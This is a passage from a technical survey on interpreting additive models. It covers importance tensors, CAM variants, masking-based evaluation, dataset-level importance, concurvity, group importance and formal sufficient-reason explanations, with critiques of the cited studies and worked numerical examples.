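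An ordinary order-2 polynomial doesn't need rewriting, because its gradient changes at a constant rate along a straight line and the average gradient therefore equals the gradient at the midpoint. The score measured from any reference z is (xᵢ − zᵢ) times the derivative halfway between z and x. For the product at (1, 0) with z = (½, ½), the midpoint is (¾, ¼), the derivatives are ¼ and ¾, and the scores are again ⅛ and −⅜. A user can therefore choose a reference that suits the question, such as an average digit or a typical 8, with almost no extra computation.

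Averaging the scores over many reference images from the training data avoids blindness to a single colour but takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the black image, arguing that people assign blame by comparing an event with the absence of its cause, and that a reference should represent this absence and produce a neutral prediction. In a TPAM classifier, an all-zero image scores only the constant b for each class. If these constants differ, the image scores higher for some classes than for others, and the importance tensor leaves out this difference.

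### Polynomials on top of a convolutional network

Chen and colleagues also use TPAM as the last stage of a convolutional network. Such a network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that each show how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. An older method, the class activation map (CAM), multiplies each feature map by one weight for the chosen class and adds the results to get a coarse map of the regions that supported the class.

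P-CAM replaces the single weight per map with the importance tensor:

1. Put a TPAM classifier after the last convolutional layer and train it on the feature maps.
2. For an image, compute the TPAM importance score of every number in the feature maps.
3. Add up the scores at each position across all the maps.
4. Normalise the result and set negative values to zero.

A feature map's contribution can then vary between positions and depend on other feature maps through the interactions. PI-CAM adds a masking step. It enlarges each feature map to the image's size and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the areas where the pattern is weak. The network processes each masked image, and PI-CAM computes an importance tensor from the new feature maps. It subtracts the tensor for a plain reference image, usually all white or all black, and adds up the results for all the feature maps. A layer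 with 512 maps therefore needs 512 passes through the network for one explanation.

P-CAM's additive explanation starts at the feature maps. The network is P(A), where A = f(x) is the set of feature maps that the convolutional layers f compute from the image x. The importance formula divides P(A) among the entries of A and does not use f. A feature at the centre of the map can respond to a watermark in a corner of the photograph, because values in late layers depend on large areas of the image. P-CAM would then highlight the centre. Its scores would correctly describe how the polynomial used the feature, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on what the photograph shows at the centre.

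PI-CAM involves the earlier layers, because it changes the image and recomputes the feature maps. But the scores it adds up belong to positions in the feature maps, and it does not trace them back to pixels. Neither method turns the network into an additive model of the image's pixels.

The zero reference is less of a problem at this stage. In many networks, a zero in a feature map means that the pattern did not appear, which is closer to a real absence than a black pixel is. However, there may be no image whose feature maps are all zero. Setting negative values to zero in the last step also removes evidence against the class, so the final map no longer adds up to the class score.

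### Tests by masking

Chen and colleagues compared TPAM's importance tensors with two post-hoc methods applied to the same model. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, which includes KernelSHAP. LIME fits a linear stand-in to the model's predictions for randomly masked copies of an image. The tests used 2,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. There were four measures:

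- Average drop is the average percentage fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the image according to the map. Rises count as zero.
- Average increase is the percentage of images for which the probability rises when only the top 25% of pixels remain on a plain background.
- Insertion adds pixels to a plain image, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the resulting probability curve.
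- Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures the area under that curve.

Lower values are better for average drop and deletion, and higher values are better for the other two.

| Dataset and method | Average drop | Average increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LIME | 9.97 | 23.04 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, SHAP | 1.02 | 64.73 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, TPAM tensor | 0.84 | 67.95 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
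| Fashion-MNIST, LIME | 48.13 | 10.90 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, SHAP | 21.75 | 34.26 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST, TPAM tensor | 21.29 | 37.30 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The tensor did much better than LIME and slightly better than SHAP. It tied with SHAP on deletion for Fashion-MNIST, despite the paper's claim that it beat SHAP on every measure.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tensor's lead over SHAP to approximation errors in SHAP, since the tensor comes directly from the model's weights. This is plausible but hard to check, because the paper doesn't state which version of SHAP or which reference it used. If the tested TPAM had order 2, like most of those in the paper's accuracy comparison, exact Shapley values of the class score, with a black image as the reference, would have been identical to the tensor. The small gap would then come from estimation error, a different reference, or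 SHAP explaining the probability instead of the class score.

The paper also doesn't state what value replaced the removed pixels, and this choice can change which method ranks best. For example, in the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ at (0.6, 0.9), replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 1.2 and replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by 0.9, so x₁ should be removed first. If the replacement value is ½, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.4, so x₂ should be removed first. Importance scores computed relative to 0, which are 1.2 and 0.9, therefore give the best removal order in the first test and the worst in the second.

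Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this for linear models in general. When zeros replace the removed features, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients achieve the best possible deletion score. When the test adds random noise instead, the best methods use the gradient without multiplying it by the input. They also scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of replacement. Similarly, the 2020 article on baselines found that explanations measured from a blurred image did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

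Interactions weaken this advantage. Suppose one pixel contributes 0.6 alone, and two others contribute 1.0 only as a pair. The zero-referenced scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first pixel is deleted first, which lowers the output by 0.6. Deleting either pixel of the pair first would lower it by 1.0. The tensor therefore no longer guarantees the best deletion order in a TPAM model, but it still measures contributions relative to zero, the value the test would substitute for deleted pixels.

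If masked MNIST pixels were replaced with black, this favoured the zero-referenced tensor in another way. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so a map loses no score for leaving out the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Insertion on a black background has the same flaw, because all the gaps are there from the start. Black is still a reasonable choice for digits, because removing ink leaves something that looks like handwriting, but repeating the tests with grey, white and pixels from other digits would show how much of the tensor's lead depends on the replacement.

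Insertion also has a problem that a different replacement may not solve. Picard and colleagues found that insertion ranked methods more stably than deletion did, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. A high score may therefore reflect the pixels that first make a nearly blank image recognisable, rather than those the model used in the complete image.

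Chen and colleagues also measured the maps' smoothness by their variance, treating lower variance as better. On MNIST the variance was 0.0089 for TPAM, 0.0091 for a linear model and 0.0221 for SPAM. They attribute TPAM's result to its ability to capture interactions between positions, but the linear model has no interactions and was almost as smooth. Smoothness is also a poor guide to a map's accuracy. On the digits with the coded corner patch, an edge detector traced the digit's shape and produced a more natural-looking map than an Integrated Gradients variant averaged over training images. Only the Integrated Gradients map showed that the network was using the patch.

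P-CAM and PI-CAM were compared with six older CAM methods on two convolutional networks and two photograph collections, using four measures, for a total of 16 comparisons. PI-CAM had the best result in seven, P-CAM in five and an older method in four. Many margins were small, and which of the two new methods did better depended on the measure. PI-CAM led more clearly on a separate test with 2,000 bird photographs, which measured how much of each map's total brightness fell inside a box around the bird. It reached 82% with one network and 78% with the other, while P-CAM reached 70% and 72%, similar to the older methods. But a map can score well on this test by highlighting the bird even if the network relied on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to such tests in 2017, using the example of a butterfly photograph in which the leaf also contributed to the prediction.

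## Importance over a whole dataset and the effect of correlated features

An importance vector or tensor explains one prediction. Ranking features for a whole dataset requires summarising their contributions over all the cases, and the common summaries can give different rankings even when the features are independent. When features are correlated, models that make identical predictions can produce almost any ranking.

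### Four summaries of the same model

Suppose an additive model predicts rents, in hundreds of euros a month, from three independent features:

- Half of the flats are large. A large flat adds 1 to the rent and a small one subtracts 1.
- One flat in ten has a roof terrace, which adds 4.5. Not having one subtracts 0.5.
- Half of the flats are furnished. Furnishing has no main effect but interacts with size. The pair adds 0.5 for small furnished flats and large unfurnished ones, and subtracts 0.5 for the rest.

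A term's mean absolute contribution is its average size, ignoring the sign. For the terrace, it is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Explainable boosting machines use this summary.

Every term here averages to zero, so a term's variance is its average squared contribution. Dividing this variance by the variance of the prediction gives the term's Sobol index. A term's covariance with the prediction is the average, over the cases, of the term's contribution times the prediction's deviation from its own average.

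| Term | Mean absolute contribution | Variance | Sobol index | Covariance with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 29% | 1.00 |
| Roof terrace | 0.90 | 2.25 | 64% | 2.25 |
| Size with furnishing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 7% | 0.25 |

Size ranks first by mean absolute contribution, but the terrace ranks first by variance, because squaring gives more weight to large effects in a few cases. Both measures give very rare features low importance. If a disease raises the score by 5 but affects one patient in a thousand, its mean absolute contribution is 0.01 and its variance is 0.025, even though it may determine the prediction for those who have it.

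The fourth summary shuffles one column of the data and measures how much accuracy falls. If the model is correct, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of all the terms that contain it. The increase is 2.5 for size, 4.5 for the terrace and 0.5 for furnishing. Unlike the other three summaries, shuffling uses the actual outcomes. A curve fitted to pure noise can have a large mean absolute contribution, but shuffling its feature in held-out data does not change the error on average.

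Shuffling counts the interaction in full for both of its features. A variance summary can do the same, which gives totals of 1.25 for size and 0.25 for furnishing. It can also divide the interaction equally, which gives 1.125 and 0.125, or leave it out, which gives 1.00 and 0 and would make furnishing look useless.

The result is different if we divide the interaction within each prediction, as Shapley values do, and then average the absolute scores. Size gets half of the interaction, which is ±0.25, so its absolute score is 1.25 in half of the flats and 0.75 in the other half. The mean is 1.00, the same as without the interaction.

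### The importance of a group

Several related features can matter together although each ranks low. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, proposed adding up the contributions of a group's features in each case before taking the absolute value:

I = (1/N) Σ |f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)|

The outer sum runs over the N training cases, and the group contains m features. For size and terrace, the absolute value of the summed contributions is 5.5 for large flats with a terrace, 3.5 for small flats with a terrace, 0.5 for large flats without one, and 1.5 for small flats without one. The average over all training cases is 1.35, which is less than the sum of the two separate importances (1.90) because the contributions partly cancel in some flats.

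Users can define groups after training, without retraining the model, and the groups may overlap. A group of one feature has that feature's usual importance, and adding a feature with a flat curve doesn't change a group's importance. A group's importance is never greater than the sum of its members' importances. On six of seven test datasets, calculating group importance this way was about ten times as fast as shuffling whole groups of columns, and on the seventh it was slightly faster.

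The formula includes only main effects, so an interaction between two features in a group does not count towards that group's importance, even though Bosschieter and colleagues give missed interactions as one reason for looking at groups. Adding the interaction's contribution inside the absolute value would correct this.

They also suggest dividing a group's importance by that of all the features together, as a counterpart to the share of variance explained. This share can exceed 100%. They call such cases pathological, but one of their own simulations is an example. In that simulation, the outcome is 1 when x is greater than z and 0 otherwise, so the two curves have opposite slopes. Suppose the curves are straight lines with slopes 1 and −1, and x and z range from 0 to 10. Each feature then has an importance of about 2.5. If x and z are independent, the pair has an importance of 3.3. If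 z is always within 2 of x, the contributions nearly cancel and the pair's importance is only 1, so each feature's share is about 250%.

The method's first case study predicted a set of depressive symptoms from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. It sorted 154 measurements into nine groups. Five groups were more important than emotional stability, the most important single feature. The most important group, life events and trauma, had only five features among the top 20. Twelve of the group's features classify life events by whether they were chronic, controllable, and good or bad. These features are highly correlated, so the model gave each a small share of their combined effect.

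A group of features can contribute substantially to the model's sum without being needed for accuracy. A model trained on only the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, although the other six all had substantial importance. Rankings also varied between methods. Neuropsychological tests came third by this measure, fifth by shuffling groups, and seventh in an earlier study that also used shuffling. Bosschieter and colleagues prefer their own ranking because it agrees better with the literature on depression, but that agreement is weak support for a measure meant to reveal what single-feature rankings miss.

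The second case study predicted death within 90 days of a hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of neighbourhood measures, such as income, education and internet access, had about eight times the importance of race and more importance than age and sex combined. This comparison favours the group because a group's importance tends to grow with the number of useful features in it. Ten independent features with equal effects together have about three times the importance of one. Only 0.3% of the patients died, so the curves are based on roughly 300 deaths.

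### Identical features

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and take the values −1 and 1 equally often. The three models below then make the same prediction for every case. Each cell outside the last column gives the value for x₁ and then for x₂.

| Model | Mean absolute contribution | Variance | Covariance with prediction | Error added by shuffling | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
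| x₁ | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 5 / 4 | 25 / 16 | 5 / −4 | 50 / 32 | 1 |
| x₁/2 + x₂/2 | ½ / ½ | ¼ / ¼ | ½ / ½ | ½ / ½ | 1 |

The prediction has a variance of 1, so x₁ has a Sobol index of 2,500% in the second model. The covariances always add up to the variance of the prediction, but one of them can be negative. Shuffling x₁ in the second model creates cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data, and the predictions for those cases reach ±9. Only the importance of the pair is the same for all three models.

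The models are equally accurate, so which one results depends on the fitting procedure. Backfitting assigns the whole effect to the feature it fits first, while an explainable boosting machine takes small steps that divide the effect almost equally among the correlated features.

### Concurvity

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c and curves g₁ to gₙ, not all zero, such that

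c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ) = 0

for every case in the data. Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes its curves but none of its predictions for those cases. For the identical features, x₁ − x₂ is always zero, and adding four times x₁ − x₂ to the model x₁ gives 5x₁ − 4x₂. Real data more often contain sums that are nearly zero, so very different curves fit almost equally well.

A table of correlations between the features can miss concurvity. If x₁ is normally distributed around zero and x₂ is its absolute value, the two are uncorrelated, but a curve in x₁ can reproduce x₂ exactly. In a neural additive model trained on such data, the fitted curves for x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.92.

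Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, was stable. Importances varied much more for strongly correlated features, such as longitude and latitude, or the numbers of bedrooms and households. The contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other out, so both features looked more important than they were. Rich Caruana, who helped develop explainable boosting machines, had expected interactions to be the hard part of this research, but he later described correlations as a serious problem, in a remark quoted by Enouen and Liu.

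### Different learners, different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares nine kinds of additive model without interactions, trained on ten classification datasets of 457 to 284,807 cases. Mean AUC across the datasets was 0.866 for explainable boosting machines and for XGBoost restricted to main effects, 0.865 for splines, and 0.864 for the fused lasso additive model (FLAM). FLAM penalises every step in a curve, so it tends to produce flat curves.

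On COMPAS data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, three models predicted reoffending with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 but learned different effects for race and length of stay. Race had an effect in splines and FLAM but almost none in a greedy version of the boosting machine, which always improves the most useful feature next instead of taking features in rotation. Risk rose steeply with length of stay in splines but stayed flat in FLAM.

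The greedy model's flat curve for race correctly describes how that model uses race, but the data may still contain a racial difference, because correlated features can carry the same information. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for bias with models that spread effects over many features.

They also measured how the greedy version treated small groups. On census data used to predict income, its log-loss was 5.3% higher than the ordinary boosting machine's overall, 5.2% higher for white people, and 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". Removing race from the ordinary boosting machine raised the loss by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for a group of 311 Native Americans. The COMPAS results are less convincing because the groups were so small. The greedy version's loss was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants but 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans.

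To measure how widely a model spreads its effects across features, Chang and colleagues start with only the constant and add the fitted curves back one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the error most. They plot the remaining error, scaled from 100 down to 0, and take the area under the plot. An area near 0 means a few features account for almost all of the reduction in error, while an area near 50 means the reduction is spread evenly across features. The average area was 20.4 for the ordinary boosting machine, 17.2 for FLAM and 16.2 for the greedy version.

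In another test, Chang and colleagues measured how well each learner recovers known curves. They kept the real features, generated new outcomes from fitted models of five kinds, and compared the learned curves with the true ones. Learners did best on data from a model of their own kind. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst learner to 100 for the best. In the worst case over the five kinds, FLAM averaged 53.8, XGBoost 52.2, the boosting machine 38.1, splines 35.1 and the greedy version 22.8.

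The same test casts doubt on one of the paper's examples. In real intensive-care data, the boosting machine's curve for blood pressure drops near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the drops to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those thresholds. But when a smooth spline model generated the outcomes, the tree-based learners still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so at least part of the pattern may come from the learner.

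### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × the average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The penalty applies to the curves' outputs, so it also works when x₂ is the absolute value of x₁. In that case, it reduced the size of the correlation between the curves from 0.92 to 0.03. Perfect concurvity is impossible if every pair of curves is uncorrelated.

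In a simulation where the outcome equalled x₁, the penalty had almost no effect when x₁ and x₂ were independent. When the two were identical, unpenalised models used both, while penalised models tended to pick one at random. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised models picked x₁, the correct feature, more often.

On California house prices, the penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made importances more consistent between runs. The prediction error rose from 0.58 to 0.64, which Siems and colleagues describe as maintaining high accuracy. However, linear regression had an error of 0.735 on this dataset in Radenovic and colleagues' comparison. By that comparison, the penalty removes more than a third of the curves' improvement over straight lines.

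The penalty can also remove a real effect. In the earlier backfitting example, large flats were usually central, and the correct contributions were ±2 for size and ±1 for location. Both features are yes-or-no, so their curves have only two values each, and the size of the correlation between them is 0.5 however large or small the effects are. The only way to avoid the penalty is to flatten one curve completely. If location's curve is flattened, the best contribution for size becomes ±2.5 instead of the correct ±2.

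Another remedy, PatternGAM, rescales each curve after training so that it predicts the outcome as well as possible on its own. In the earlier example, the curves 5x₁ and −4x₂ both become x. According to Enouen and Liu, this suits data where the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The rescaled curves no longer add up to the prediction.

### The range across good models

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. In the paper's main experiments, a model belongs to the set if its loss is at most 1% above the minimum. The loss includes penalties for large contributions and for the number of steps in the curves.

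With a fixed set of steps, a model is a list of step heights ω. The method works as follows:

1. Find the best model, and measure how quickly the loss rises as the step heights move away from it.
2. Use this to build an ellipsoid, (ω − c)ᵀQ(ω − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix Q sets the shape.
3. Adjust c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while nearly all the models sampled from it stay below the loss limit.
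4. For models with fewer steps, require neighbouring steps to have equal heights, and take the part of the ellipsoid that satisfies this.

The third step took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three datasets, and the fourth less than a thousandth of a second.

The ellipsoid gives each feature's lowest and highest mean absolute contribution across all good models. In diabetes data, blood glucose had by far the highest minimum and maximum, so every good model relies on it heavily. Body mass index and age also had high minimums. These ranges are stronger evidence of importance than a ranking from one model, although they hold only for this class of models and this loss limit.

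Separate importance ranges for each feature can still mislead when features are correlated. Each of the two identical thermometers has a minimum importance of zero because the other can replace it, but the pair has an importance of 1 in every model that predicts equally well. Someone who removed every feature with a minimum of zero would remove both thermometers.

The set can also show whether a jump in a curve is reliable. In intensive-care data, Zhong and colleagues found that the risk curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, dipped sharply near 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, while some of the others had an upward one. The bin at that point contained only 0.012% of the cases, so its height barely affected the loss.

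Chang and colleagues found a drop at almost the same place, 332, in what appears to be the same data, but explained it differently. Healthier patients often had no PF ratio measurement, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a value given to every patient without a measurement should be common, and 0.012% of the 24,508 cases that Chang and colleagues used is only about three patients. Perhaps the two studies prepared the data differently, or the unstable bin lies next to the one with the filled-in values.

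Users can also ask for a different curve and get the closest model in the set. For example, the diabetes model's curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60, and the search for a steadily decreasing curve took 0.04 seconds. When Zhong and colleagues asked to flatten the jump completely, the closest good model kept a small one. The main drawback is that the reader has a very large collection of models to understand instead of one. Zhong and colleagues suggest an interactive display might help.

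### Training with hidden features

The masked training that Enouen and Liu introduced in *InstaSHAP* makes the curves unique by also asking what each feature can predict without the others. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a case and hide a random group of its features.
2. Use the conditional average of the predictions, given the visible features, as the target.
3. Add up only the terms whose features are all visible, and adjust them to bring the sum closer to the target.

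With n features, the chance that s of them stay visible is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), the weighting that produces Shapley values. The model therefore trains mostly on cases with very few features visible or very few hidden.

For the identical thermometers, either reading determines the prediction, so the target is x₁ when only one feature is visible. The target is still x₁ when both are visible, so two curves that each equal x₁ would add up to twice the target. If the model has only main effects and must match the full prediction exactly, the result is x₁/2 + x₂/2, whichever of the three equivalent models made the predictions. If the model may also include an interaction, each curve becomes x₁ and the interaction becomes −x₁, which removes the double counting.

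Because the targets are conditional averages, x₂ gets half of the credit even if the original model ignores it. Computing the targets also requires a model that can predict from any subset of the features, which usually means training one for the purpose.

Masked training cannot compensate for terms that are too simple. In a test on photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary convolutional network was correct 65.0% of the time. An additive model that used each image patch separately reached 33.2%, and one that allowed interactions within blocks of 3 × 3 patches reached only 46.8%. Enouen and Liu conclude that one score per patch leaves out much of what the network does.

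### Separating interaction from dependence

Conditional averages can also create interaction terms that reflect only information the features share. Enouen and Liu distinguish these from real interactions by the sign of the term's covariance with the prediction. They use "synergy" for a positive covariance and "redundancy" for a negative one.

In Bordt and von Luxburg's example of x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features, a correlation of 0.5 gives main effects of 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂ and an interaction of −0.5(x₁ + x₂). The variances of the three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the prediction's variance is 3. The terms' covariances with the prediction are 2.25, 2.25 and −1.5, which do add up to 3. The negative covariance correctly identifies the interaction term as redundancy, since the model contains no interaction.

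A dataset can contain both redundancy and interactions between features. Enouen and Liu illustrate redundancy with elevation and soil type, which are correlated and both help to predict which trees grow on a plot. A model with only main effects reached 72.4% accuracy, while one with some interactions reached 82.2%. Redundancy alone cannot explain this gap, because a main-effects model can fit any sum of single-feature effects, even when the features are correlated. The data must also contain real interactions, and a single covariance mixes their effects with those of redundancy.

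König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate them with a method called DIP. They start from the loss in explained variance when a feature is left out and the model retrained, and split it into three parts:

loss when left out = variance explained alone + interaction − dependence

To find the interaction part, they fit the best model that has no interactions between the feature and all the others. The variance of what this model misses is the interaction part. If g₁ is the feature's contribution in this model and g₂ is that of all the other features, then

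dependence = Var(E[g₁ | the others]) + Var(E[g₂ | the feature]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂)

The two variances measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution. In the backfitting example with correlated size and location, the rents have a variance of 7, and the result is:

| Feature | Explained alone | Interaction | Dependence | Loss when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.25 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
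| Location | 4.00 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

Location explains more than half of the variance by itself, but leaving it out costs little because size carries much of the same information.

Dependence can also be negative, which makes features more useful together than apart. In an example by König and colleagues, homework adds 4 points to a student's exam result and a review session adds 2, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Students who attended the session have the same average result as those who skipped it, so attendance alone explains none of the variance. Removing attendance from a model that includes homework still loses 0.75 of the 3 units of variance, even though the two features do not interact.

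The effects of interaction and dependence between features can cancel exactly. If y = x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent and normal, each feature explains half of the variance. The same is true for y = x₁ + x₂ + √6x₁x₂ when the features have a correlation of 0.5. No calculation based only on how much variance each group of features explains could distinguish these cases, but DIP gives an interaction part of 26% in the second case and zero in the first.

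König and colleagues applied the method to 6,496 wines. Leaving out residual sugar or density worsened predictions of quality the most. Sugar predicts little alone and matters mainly in combination with other features. It also makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each hides the other's effect unless the model includes both. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors, but leaving it out barely worsened predictions because volatile acidity and other features could replace it. For California house prices, most of the importance of longitude and latitude came from interactions.

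The decomposition needs three extra model fits per feature and applies only to squared error. It describes what the features could predict in the best possible model, so it doesn't show how a particular model uses them. For the identical thermometers, it shows that each feature explains everything on its own and that leaving either one out doesn't increase the error, which is true of all three equivalent models.

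### Short explanations or stable ones

When a dataset contains two copies of a feature, a short explanation gives all the credit to one copy, while a stable explanation gives half to each. Enouen and Liu describe this as a fundamental conflict because no single set of curves can do both.

Giving one of several correlated features all the credit leaves fewer curves to read, but the choice of feature can be arbitrary. With the correlation penalty, the importances of longitude and latitude in the California models formed two clusters, because some runs relied mainly on longitude and others on latitude. Two analysts with the same data could therefore name different features as important. The feature left out may also be the one that someone needs to check, as with race in the COMPAS models.

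Sharing importance among correlated features is more stable but can hide an important signal. If twelve features are copies of one another and split a total importance of 1 equally, each has an importance of about 0.08 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.2. An analyst who keeps only the top few features might discard all twelve.

The choice depends on the purpose. A clinic that pays for every test has good reason to want a model that uses only one of two equivalent tests, while an auditor looking for racial differences needs a model that doesn't attribute them to other features. Reporting the importance of the whole group avoids dividing the credit among its features, but the analyst has to know which features belong together. Group importance can also hide a model's sensitivity to errors in a single feature. For 5x₁ − 4x₂, the pair has an importance of 1, even though the predictions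 will be badly wrong if one thermometer breaks.

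## What an explanation settles about a decision

Someone who wants to understand a model's decision may have all of its component functions, the list of contributions to one prediction, or only an importance vector. All three can describe that prediction correctly, but they differ in what a reader can conclude about other inputs, such as the same patient without a fever.

### What follows about other inputs

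Take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Measured from zero, its importance vector is (½, ½), which may suggest that setting one feature to zero would halve the score. In fact, the whole score disappears. A reader can work out the following about two other inputs:

| What the reader has | Prediction at (0, 1) | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All component functions | 0 | 2 |
| Contributions at (1, 1): interaction 1, no main effects | 0 | Unknown |
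| Importance vector at (1, 1): ½ and ½ | Unknown | Unknown |

These contributions use zero as the reference input, so setting x₁ to zero removes every term that contains x₁ and leaves the others unchanged. In the same way, a reader can work out the prediction for any mixture of the actual input and the reference, which covers 2ⁿ inputs for n features. The contributions don't determine the prediction at (2, 1), though. The function x₁²x₂ has the same contributions at (1, 1), but its value at (2, 1) is 4 instead of 2.

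Contributions measured from averages support a different conclusion. In the earlier functional ANOVA split, where the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the constant and the three contributions are each ¼. Removing the two terms that contain x₁ leaves ½, which is the average prediction when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is unknown, not the prediction at x₁ = 0.

A term's contribution is also the same for all cases with the same values of that term's features. In a model with only main effects, if age contributes +0.35 for one patient aged 86, it contributes +0.35 for every patient aged 86. A pair's contribution is guaranteed to be the same only for patients who match on both features. An importance score for age includes a share of each interaction involving age, so it is guaranteed to be the same only for patients who match on age and on every feature that interacts with it.

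The component functions give the prediction for any single input. But people often ask about many inputs at once, for example whether any change to an applicant's debts could reverse a loan decision. Answering that takes a search, which can be slow even when the whole model is public.

### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision once someone sets a cut-off. The patient in the simplified pneumonia model had a score of −1.00, or a probability of death of 0.27, with contributions of +1.00 from fever and +0.35 from age. Suppose the hospital admits every patient whose predicted risk reaches a cut-off:

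| Cut-off | In log-odds | Admitted if fever contributed 0? | Admitted if age contributed 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.10 | No | No |
| 20% | −1.39 | No | Yes |
| 10% | −2.20 | Yes | Yes |

With a cut-off of 25%, each contribution is necessary for admission. With 20%, only fever is necessary. With 10%, the patient would still be admitted after removing either contribution alone, but not after removing both, because the score would then be −2.35. The contributions are the same in all three cases, so a list of them can't explain the decision unless it also gives the cut-off.

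Two features that contribute equally in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, even within one prediction. Suppose a patient's log-odds start at −2 and two features each contribute +0.5. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability by 6.3 percentage points, and the other raises it by 8.7.

A cut-off can create an interaction in the decision even when the score has none. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the score x₁ + x₂ has only main effects. But a rule that approves cases with a score of at least 2 approves only (1, 1), so the decision is the product x₁x₂.

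### Sufficient reasons, minimal changes and redundant features

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study explanations that refer directly to the decision:

- A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.
- A contrastive reason is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed.
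- A redundant feature is one that never affects the decision, for any input.

The smallest sufficient or contrastive reason is usually the most useful, since the set of all features is always sufficient. For example, suppose a lender approves loans with a score of at least 0, and an applicant scores 1.5. The model has a constant of −0.3 and four main effects:

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest possible contribution | Possible loss |
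|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Debts | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Age | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

If income and debts stay fixed, the other two features can lower the score by at most 0.7, so the applicant is still approved. Income and debts are therefore a sufficient reason. Income and years in job are another, because debts and age can lower the score by at most 1.4. No single feature is sufficient, so both pairs are smallest sufficient reasons, and "why was this loan approved?" has two equally correct answers. The smallest contrastive reason is income alone, since it can lower the score by 2.0.

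A sufficient reason, unlike the importance vector, guarantees the same decision for other applicants who share the features it names. Every applicant with this income and these debts will get a loan from this model, whatever their age or years in the job.

### What a program can compute quickly

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz analyse how the time to compute these explanations grows with the model's size. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. "Hard" means that a fast method would also give a fast way to decide whether any logical formula has a solution, and nobody has found such a way. The letters name the type of problem: NP for finding a solution, coNP for proving that none exists, and #P for counting solutions. The results are for models with only main effects, and those for Shapley values assume independent features.

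| Task | Few values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP) |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP) |
| Detect a redundant feature | Hard (coNP) | Fast | Hard (coNP) |
| Shapley values of the score | Fast | Fast | Hard (#P) |
| Shapley values of the decision | Hard (#P) | Hard (#P) | Hard (#P) |

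The fast method for sufficient reasons follows the loan example:

1. For each feature, find the lowest value of its curve and subtract it from the current contribution. The result is the feature's possible loss. (For a rejected applicant, use the highest value instead.)
2. Sort the features by possible loss, largest first.
3. Fix them in that order until the remaining features can't lower the score below the cut-off.

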